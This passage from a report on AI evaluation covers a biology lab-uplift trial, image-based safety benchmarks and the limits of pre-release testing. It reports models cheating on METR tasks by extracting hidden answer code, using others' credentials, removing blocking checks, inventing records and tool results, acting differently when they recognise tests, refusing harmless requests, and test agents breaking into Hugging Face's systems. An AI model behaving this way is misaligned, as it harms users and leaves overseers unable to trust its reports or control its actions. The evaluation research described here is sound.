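OpenAI has used a separate set of 350 SecureBio questions, which it calls "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology". In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it reports that every model it tested beat the average human score of 40%, with o3, a reasoning model from earlier that year, scoring highest. This 40% isn't comparable to the 22% for VCT because the questions are different. The two gpt-oss models accept only text, so if they were among the models that beat the human average, a model can do well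 on a supposedly multimodal test without receiving its images.

### What happened when beginners used models in a laboratory

A model can answer laboratory questions well and still be of limited help to someone doing the lab work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on five tasks that represent parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

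The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without had a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models greatly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them.

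Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked stages, but these results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late stage of a task has already passed the earlier ones.

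### Why test scores and real help can differ

Test questions leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult for a beginner. An expert writes the question in the correct technical terms, includes the relevant details and, if there is a picture, chooses one that shows the problem. A beginner in the laboratory has to realise that something is wrong, decide what to photograph and work out what to ask.

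The beginner must also recognise a bad answer. In the trial, models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks. People with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without, but both groups' requests were correct about equally often. An expert might have spotted the errors and asked the model again.

Some of the difficulty is physical. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills such as sterile technique and judging the health of cells better from a demonstration than from text. So a beginner may gain more from seeing the correct movement than from showing a model a photograph. If so, the form of the model's output would matter as much as its ability to read images.

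The trial offers only weak evidence about the effect of image input. About 60% of the people in the model group uploaded images, and those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. But people may upload more images when their experiments are going badly, which could hide a benefit. A future trial could measure the effect by giving a third group the same models without image input.

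The participants may also have used the models poorly. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models, but some people in the model group barely used them during the trial. Heavier users did not do noticeably better at cell culture. More use alone might therefore not have helped, though better training might have.

When the trial began in the summer of 2025, participants could use Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, among others. GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. Current models read laboratory images better and can check more of their own work with tools, so they may give beginners more help. The trial also left out some real obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong's group warns against treating the result as a worst-case estimate of what advanced models could do.

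### How many tests of dangerous ability use images?

Most of the tests in OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra involve code or data. The table covers three groups of tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

| Area | Number of tests | What the model works with |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, for the highest risk level | 4 | Genetic or protein sequences and laboratory measurements |
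| Cybersecurity, automated tests | 6 | Source code, compiled programs and software tools |
| AI research and development | 5 | Code, datasets and computing hardware |

None of the 15 descriptions mentions a photograph, a screenshot or a sound recording. Some datasets in the research tests may contain images, but the model would normally write a program to process them.

TroubleshootingBench, a test for a lower level of biological risk, is also based on written material. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used, introduced mistakes and described the failed results, which meant they had already interpreted the experiment for the model. VCT, which SecureBio ran for OpenAI, is the card's clearest example of a test that normally includes images, though OpenAI doesn't state how many of the questions Astra answered included them.

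For the card's short section on vision, OpenAI gave Astra forbidden requests that combined text and images and checked whether its responses were safe. A good result shows that the model handled these requests acceptably, but not whether it could have carried them out.

The heavy use of text makes sense for some dangers. Hackers work mostly with code. OpenAI defines its highest level of biological risk around an expert who wants to create a new pathogen, and sequences and measurements may matter more to that expert than photographs. The level below concerns a beginner trying to produce a known pathogen. Image tests are most important at this lower level, because a beginner is most likely to need help interpreting what is on the lab bench.

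Text-only tests can miss cybersecurity abilities too. Meta gave its Code World Model only two basic command-line tools and acknowledges that this may have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. The missing tools Meta lists include ones for operating browsers and other graphical interfaces, which a model that uses screens well could use to reach software that has no command line. Meta also excluded multimodal tasks from the whole assessment, which is reasonable for a model designed to write code. But Meta compared the model with Llama 4 Maverick, which accepts images, so the comparison doesn't cover everything Maverick can do.

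The same pattern appeared earlier, in 2024, when OpenAI assessed GPT-4o for four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. OpenAI says the tests covered the model's text abilities. Only persuasion was also tested with speech, although voice was the main new feature of the release.

Outsiders often can't work out what a test contained. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports were generally weak at giving examples of test material and listing test conditions. For each test, a developer could state how many questions include images or sound and give the model's score with and without them. This would reveal little about the questions' dangerous content but would show whether a rise in the score came from better vision or better knowledge of biology.

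## Does safe behaviour learned from text carry over to images?

A model that can help with something dangerous may still refuse. Developers train models to refuse during post-training, mostly with written requests. A model may therefore refuse a harmful written request but comply when the harm is clear only from a photograph, or only from the photograph and the question together.

The evidence is mixed. On standard tests in early 2026, GPT-5.2 was about as safe with images as without them, but some competitors were clearly less safe with images. Older models usually recognised overt harm better than everyday dangers visible only in the image. All the results below are for models released before September 2026, so they don't cover the current flagships.

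### Why a refusal may not transfer

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse written questions about making a certain poison. The model learns to link refusal with the internal vectors that such questions produce. A vision encoder or a layer that converts image patches processes a photograph of the ingredients separately. The refusal may carry over if the resulting vectors resemble those of the written question. Otherwise, the model may recognise every ingredient and still give the recipe. Later training on captions, charts and ordinary questions could also weaken refusals, because nearly all of those examples call for an answer.

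Some dangers are harder to notice because no single part of the request is harmful. A user might photograph two cleaning products and ask whether they would work better together. The model has to read both labels, know that the products react, and warn the user even though the question wasn't about safety. If the model misreads a label, more refusal training won't fix the problem.

### Comparing text and image scores

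Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, gave five models about 1,050 text prompts and 4,852 prompts with images. Refusals and harmless answers both counted as safe. Qwen3Guard, an automated moderation model, judged the replies on every test except BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias that has an answer key. BBQ measures whether a model relies on stereotypes rather than whether it refuses, so the table also gives the text average without BBQ.

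| Model | Safe in text, all five tests | Safe in text, without BBQ | Safe with images, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 90.0% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 85.3% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 89.0% | 83.3% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 84.9% | 72.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 65.8% | 68.0% |

With BBQ included, Qwen3-VL seems slightly safer with images than in text. Without BBQ, it is 6 points less safe with images, and Doubao is 13 points less safe. Even this comparison is rough, because the text and image prompts concern different harms. The researchers also removed easy prompts from three of the text tests, including BBQ, but not from the image tests. Removing them should make the models look less safe in text, so it can't explain why Doubao did worse with images.

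The models' safety differed most on internet memes, whose harmful meaning often depends on culture and context. GPT-5.2 responded safely to 88.7% of them and Grok to 55.4%. In another image test, a user guessed two people's castes from their appearance and asked Gemini 3 Pro to confirm the guess. Gemini agreed that the guess matched how these groups are stereotypically shown.

When prompts were designed to get around safeguards, GPT-5.2's replies were safe 54.3% of the time in text and 97.2% with images. These figures come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that its refusals work better with images. In text, Ma and colleagues applied 30 methods to each of 100 harmful requests, and some of the methods adapted to the model's replies. GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 on only 6 of the requests. With images, they used fixed collections of prompts, two of which date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.2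 did better on these collections than on ordinary harmful requests with images, so they may be too easy or too familiar to test it properly.

Image generators raise a related problem, because the request is in text but the harm is in the picture. The group gave 315 harmful prompts to Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Each refused about 21% of them, but Nano Banana Pro more often turned a harmful prompt into a harmless picture. With refusals counted as safe, the detailed results give safe rates of 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream, but the summary gives 60% and 48%.

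On prompts designed to get past the filters, the summary reports that Nano Banana Pro was safe 54% of the time and Seedream 20%. These figures leave out refusals. The gap is much smaller in the share of prompts that led to a harmful picture, which was 28% for Nano Banana Pro and 38% for Seedream.

### The same request in two forms

Giving a model the same request with and without an image is more informative. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who test systems by trying to make them misbehave, wrote 363 such pairs about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Human raters judged the replies of four models and, later, those of their successors.

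GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 9% of the image requests and 30% of the text requests. For GPT-5, the rates were 27% and 26%. The gap nearly closed, mainly because image requests became more effective. From Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 5% to 19% with images and from 12% to 20% with text. For Mistral's Pixtral models, it fell from 61% to 50% with images and from 63% to 60% with text. For Alibaba's Qwen models, it fell from 47% to 35% with images but rose from 31% to 33% with text.

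The size of these changes is uncertain, partly because the published results contradict each other. Another set of figures puts GPT-4o at about 7% with images and 4% in text. If those are right, GPT-5 became less safe both with images and in text. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, so the second group may have been stricter. But stricter raters would tend to raise every model's rate, and the image rates for Pixtral and Qwen fell.

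The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often, which could make them more useful for ordinary requests but also give them more chances to say something harmful. The 363 pairs aren't enough to judge whether this tradeoff was worthwhile, because every request was an attempt to get a harmful answer.

### What training in reasoning can change

Developers rarely reveal which part of their training made a new release more or less safe. *SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines one possible cause, training for reasoning, by comparing five open multimodal reasoning models with the four models from which other researchers had built them. GPT-4o-mini rated the harm in each reply from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The average success rate was 28.2% for the original models and 59.5% for the reasoning models.

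The researchers used plain text requests and versions with images designed to get around the safeguards. The table shows the average harm rating for two pairs of models over the ten topics in one of the researchers' two benchmarks.

| Model | Plain text | With an image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, original | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| R1-Onevision, its reasoning version | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, original | 2.3 | 2.5 |
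| Mulberry-Llama, its reasoning version | 2.0 | 3.4 |

R1-Onevision has a smaller gap between text and images than Qwen2.5-VL, but only because it became much less safe in text. Mulberry-Llama became slightly safer in text and clearly less safe with images. A developer who tested Mulberry-Llama only in plain text would have concluded that the new training made it safer. The image versions were also disguised, so the difference may not be due to the images alone.

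The damage varied by topic. On illegal activity, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and more than half the time against R1-Onevision. On financial advice, Qwen2.5-VL already had a harm rating of 4.0 in plain text, so it had little room to get worse. Such a high rating may reflect the judge's instructions more than any serious danger.

Reasoning sometimes helped a model recover. Fang and colleagues found that some replies ended safely after unsafe reasoning, and their figures for how often this happened range from 12% to 17%. Users who can read the reasoning would still see the harmful part. The five models are research projects, and a commercial developer might repeat its safety training after teaching a model to reason.

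### Dangers that only the picture reveals

In the studies above, most requests were openly harmful. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ordinary questions from people who don't realise they are in danger. Its benchmark, SaLAD, has 2,013 cases with real photographs, 1,070 unsafe and 943 harmless. In one unsafe case, a user asks whether a potted plant improves the look of a room. The photograph shows the plant on top of an air conditioner, whose vibrations could make it fall on someone.

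In the unsafe cases, a model had to point out the danger and explain it, and a bare refusal counted as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 18 models at 57.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 55.1% and GPT-4o at 53.8%. The average was 30.7%. The rule on refusals explains little of these low scores. When people graded some of the models' replies in more detail, they found that Claude had given no warning in 39.8% of the unsafe cases and had simply refused in 0.6%.

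Lou and colleagues then tried to find out why the models missed so much. They turned the relevant safety facts into written statements and asked the models whether each was true. The models got over 80% right, which suggests they had learned most of the facts. But every statement was true, so a model that tended to agree would do well, although it also had to give a valid explanation.

In another SaLAD test, written descriptions replaced the photographs. This should have made the models much safer if they were cautious about text and failed only on images. On a smaller set of cases, the success rate for unsafe questions rose from 32% to 36.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision, but fell from 33% to 27.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.5% to 18.5% for an InternVL2.5 model. Two earlier studies had found that descriptions made models safer. The results may differ partly because SaLAD's dangers often lie in small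 details, which the small Qwen model that wrote the descriptions may have left out.

The models sometimes gave a suitable warning without being given an image or description. Qwen2.5-VL did so in 23.5% of the unsafe cases, so some of its success with photographs probably came from general caution rather than from detecting the danger.

Training in reasoning reduced safety in one model but not in another. R1-Onevision again did worse than its original model, scoring 20.3% against 31.6% on the unsafe cases. Mixed-R1, another reasoning model built from the same original, scored 35.5%.

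### How the judge changes the result

Ma's group also used SIUO, a test in which harmless text and a harmless image can together lead to unsafe advice. All five models scored between 87% and 98%, far above the SaLAD results. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the judges also had different information. Ma's group used Qwen3Guard, a general moderation model that classifies text, and a reply saying that the plant looks lovely where it is contains no harmful words. For each unsafe case, SaLAD's judge, GPT-4o, received a written warning describing the danger the model should have mentioned.

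GPT-4o agreed with human graders 93.9% of the time on a sample of SaLAD replies. GPT-5, though more capable, agreed only 83.3% of the time because it tended to apply the written warnings too strictly. GPT-4o may also have graded its own answers leniently, and Qwen3Guard could miss the same problems as Qwen3-VL, since both come from the same developer.

### When a model refuses too much

SaLAD's harmless cases test whether a model achieves safety by refusing questions it should answer. Most models did well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 99.6% of these cases properly, compared with 94.1% for Llama 3.2 Vision and 89.1% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny. In one harmless case, Llama seems to have refused because the question contained the word "kill", giving less weight to the picture than to the text.

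Attempts to make models safer sometimes made this problem worse. The researchers told the models to refuse unsafe questions and explain why, and separately tried training them further on two sets of safety examples, VLGuard and SPA-VL. The table shows the effect on two models, each tested on 400 cases.

| Model and change | Harmless cases answered properly | Unsafe cases with a suitable warning |
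|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision, unchanged | 94% | 32% |
| With the safety instruction | 67% | 24.5% |
| With VLGuard training | 54.5% | 29.5% |
| With SPA-VL training | 100% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, unchanged | 100% | 33% |
| With the safety instruction | 100% | 41.5% |
| With VLGuard training | 94.5% | 43.5% |
| With SPA-VL training | 100% | 35% |

VLGuard training made Llama refuse or warn needlessly in almost half of the harmless cases without helping it in the unsafe ones. SPA-VL training improved results in both kinds of case, so making a model safer doesn't always make it worse in harmless cases. A test that counts every refusal as safe, as Ma's did, can't show the difference between these two outcomes.

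The balance also depends on how common dangerous photographs are. About half of SaLAD's cases are unsafe, but most photographs that people upload are probably harmless. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 are dangerous. If the models performed as they did on SaLAD, Llama 3.2 Vision would give about 3 useful warnings and about 59 needless refusals or warnings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give about 6 useful warnings and about 4 needless refusals or warnings, but it would miss about 4 of the 10 dangers.

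## Why can tests before release miss what a model will do?

Before release, testers choose the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts. After release, users make those choices, and there are far more users than testers. A test can therefore miss an ability that a model already has, or give a wrong idea of how often the model will misbehave. Better tools help to find missed abilities, but they do little to help a developer estimate how often something will go wrong in a billion conversations.

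### Weak elicitation

A model's score can be far too low when testers fail to bring out its best performance. This happened with Claude Opus 4.8 on BabyVision without a code interpreter, and with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the simpler harness. A safety team that tried only the weaker setup could release a model without the safeguards its real abilities call for.

Tests can also miss abilities by limiting how many tokens an agent may use on a task. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite only when it allowed them 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The institute tested models on seven benchmarks in all, and The Decoder reports that newer models gained the most from higher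 limits. Tests that keep a limit high enough for last year's models may therefore miss more of what this year's models can do.

A low limit is still useful for comparing models. In its tests of how long a task models can complete, AISI stops each run at 2.5 million tokens and uses simple agent software. It acknowledges that this understates the models' abilities, but the results are comparable across models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing the setup to fit the claim. To compare models, testers should hold the tasks, budget and scoring fixed. To find out what a model can do, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount. Anyone who treats a score from a comparison as the limit of a model's ability may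 underestimate the model.

No test setup is certain to show the most a model can do. In AISI's tests on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI says that testers should describe such a result as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $5, a success costs $250 on average. An attacker who can recognise a success may be willing to pay that, even though a 2% success rate looks harmless.

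The best known remedy is to test the model with several strong setups and a large budget, and to publish how its score changes with the budget. Testers still can't use a harness that nobody has built yet, so developers also need to retest released models as tools improve.

### Tests too easy or too ambiguous

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 software tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By June, METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon with the new suite.

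One reason was cheating, which for METR (2026) includes exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
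|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. An invented example shows how a few tasks can matter so much. A model honestly solves 12 of 31 long tasks, cheats on 10 and fails 9. Its success rate is 39% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester drops the tasks it cheated on and 71% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so it is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two. If it is longer than the longest tasks in the suite, the tester is extrapolating.

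None of the three rules is obviously right. Scoring a cheating attempt as zero may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the work honestly. Giving full marks would credit the model with work it never did. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR does not consider any of the estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be correct, but it is a judgement rather than a result of the test. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, and it warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

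Testers can reduce the problem by writing longer tasks, closing loopholes and reading what the model did instead of trusting the automatic score. When people reviewed GPT-5.4's runs, its estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6. But long tasks are expensive to write, and AISI's estimates for long time horizons are based on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Until more long tasks exist, testers can help most by publishing the result under each scoring rule, as METR did.

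### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. If the model then acts differently, testers will be measuring behaviour that users won't see.

Models have been good at telling tests from real use since at least 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which nine models had to sort 1,000 transcripts into the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The models were also biased towards answering "test".

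*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. The first row of the table covers every kind of test used, including mathematics and coding. The other two rows cover only alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

| Measure | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
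| GPT-5.2 labels the transcript a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Its reasoning mentions that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Its reasoning considers how overseers will judge it | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The near-perfect detection in the first row relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. The reasoning in the last row is more worrying because it took place while the model was deciding what to do.

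*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models' behavior in a test of whether coding agents respect warnings with their behavior in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the reverse of what many people fear, which is that models behave well in tests and badly afterwards. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

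The likely explanation is that the models often misjudged what the test was for. A warning in a test might be something the agent should obey, or it might be planted to see whether the agent follows instructions from an untrusted source. Agents respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they stated the right purpose in their reasoning, but only 22.8% of the time when they stated the opposite purpose, resisting planted instructions. Differences between the cases could explain these figures, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, while telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its score substantially in opposite directions. The test and real cases match only roughly, so the size of the gap between them is less certain than the effect of the stated purpose.

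A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding environment that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that this was a test and what the test was for. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and picked the most telling change from an earlier set of experiments, so other prompts may have a smaller effect.

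A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag by suggesting that high scores might block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control runs. The model might therefore have answered correctly because it was honest or because it suspected that its honesty was being tested.

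Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, seems to be growing. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as reporting more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. If so, counting the remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test.

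More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. It also helps to compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Models that scored better on their test also tended to do better in practice, so the test could still rank the models even though it got their rates wrong.

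METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a developer that notices and reports such behaviour would probably notice worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. Outsiders can't rule this out by testing the finished model, because they would need to see how the developer trained and monitored it. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups, including METR and Apollo, some access of this kind. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) criticises the agreement for falling short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

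### Failures too rare to appear

A perfectly realistic test can still miss a rare failure. If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 - p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result, which is about 3/n for large n.

If a model has no failures in 10,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures.

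| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be zero. But if a model fails on average once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 trials have about a 90% chance of missing the failure, and a billion uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

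The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A tester who runs 100 prompts 100 times each has 10,000 trials, but if failure depends mostly on the prompt, they provide little more information than 100 independent trials would. The bound is then closer to 3% than to 0.03%. Asking 10,000 questions about the same few photographs would have the same weakness.

OpenAI tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for extremist content on difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, and the published failure rate was 0.0% for each. In real use, Williams's group measured rates of 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies, respectively. An automatic grader produced these counts, and at such low rates a few grading mistakes could change them a lot. Even so, a test that always gives zero can't show whether a new model is worse than the last one.

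One remedy is to concentrate trials where failures are likely. Suppose a failure can occur only in one type of conversation, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of all conversations. If a tester runs 10,000 trials of that type without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate across all use falls to 0.00003%, or 300 failures per billion conversations. This works only if the tester has correctly guessed where the failures are.

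Developers can also search for failures automatically. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to vary tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it.

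### Simulating a release

To estimate that rate before release, Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, replayed real conversations with a new model. The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, after removing identifying details. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
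4. Count each known kind with an automatic grader. The result is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

So the new model receives messages like those people really send, including typing errors, and few clues that it is being tested. On all three measures of awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real use.

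The group analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
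| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for information. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. The group traced most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and calculated that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

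Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the usual tests' six misses were for extremism, where a series of zero results gave no indication of whether the rate would rise or fall.

However, a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, was no worse overall than the simulation, though it was less accurate on 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation was more accurate on only 3 of the 9 categories whose rates changed by less than half between the two models, and on 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by half or more. Safety teams most need to know about those larger changes, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will have them.

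The forecasts in the table also weren't complete before GPT-5.4 was released. The group registered a first set in March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. It later corrected errors in the figures for both rival methods. This is more careful than most work of its kind, but a forecast made entirely before release would be stronger evidence.

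Calculator hacking, a new kind of misbehaviour, first appeared in GPT-5.1. A search of simulated conversations would probably have found it before that release, but the group established this only afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common. A simulation is still likely to miss anything rare. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

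The simulations probably contained few or no images, which is a large gap. For technical reasons, the group left out every conversation with an attached file, and an uploaded photograph would normally be an attachment. The paper reports no results for images, so its error rates can't be assumed to apply to a user who photographs two cleaning products and asks about mixing them. The group also left out business accounts, temporary chats and use through OpenAI's programming interface.

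Adding photographs would help, but old conversations can only show what people asked of an old model. If a new model could suddenly read laboratory instruments, users would start sending kinds of pictures they hadn't sent before. Williams and colleagues say their results don't show that the method would still work after such a change in ability. The method is therefore weakest for emergent abilities and best suited to a new model that people will use much like the last one.

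Researchers outside OpenAI can make similar but less accurate forecasts using public conversations. When the group replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### When a test reaches real systems

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. If the new model is allowed to send real messages and change real files during a test, it can cause the damage the test was supposed to predict. A second model can make up the tools' responses instead, but mistakes in those responses may show the new model that it is being tested.

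Williams's group tried to improve these invented responses with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The group gave the second model a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of earlier tool responses, and permission to read but not change network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated sessions. It picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it did so only 11.6% of the time. A stronger model might still detect differences that this judge missed.

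In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. The scores depended on the assumptions that the agents couldn't get out and couldn't cooperate, and both were false. The agents' interest in the scoring also shows that a model can cause real harm by cheating on a test.

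### The gap between tests and real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. More than 100 experts helped to prepare the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

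The report came out in February, and METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol in June supports the point about loopholes. The evidence on whether recognising a test makes models behave better is more mixed. Models clearly can tell many tests from real use, but Hsu and Arnesen's agents behaved worse in the test than in real use, so the developer would have been too pessimistic about that behaviour. However, their result concerns how agents behave, and does not show that a model will reveal a dangerous ability when a tester asks for it.

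Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because, after testing, the companies could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

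## How do developers and laws act on capabilities that cannot be predicted?

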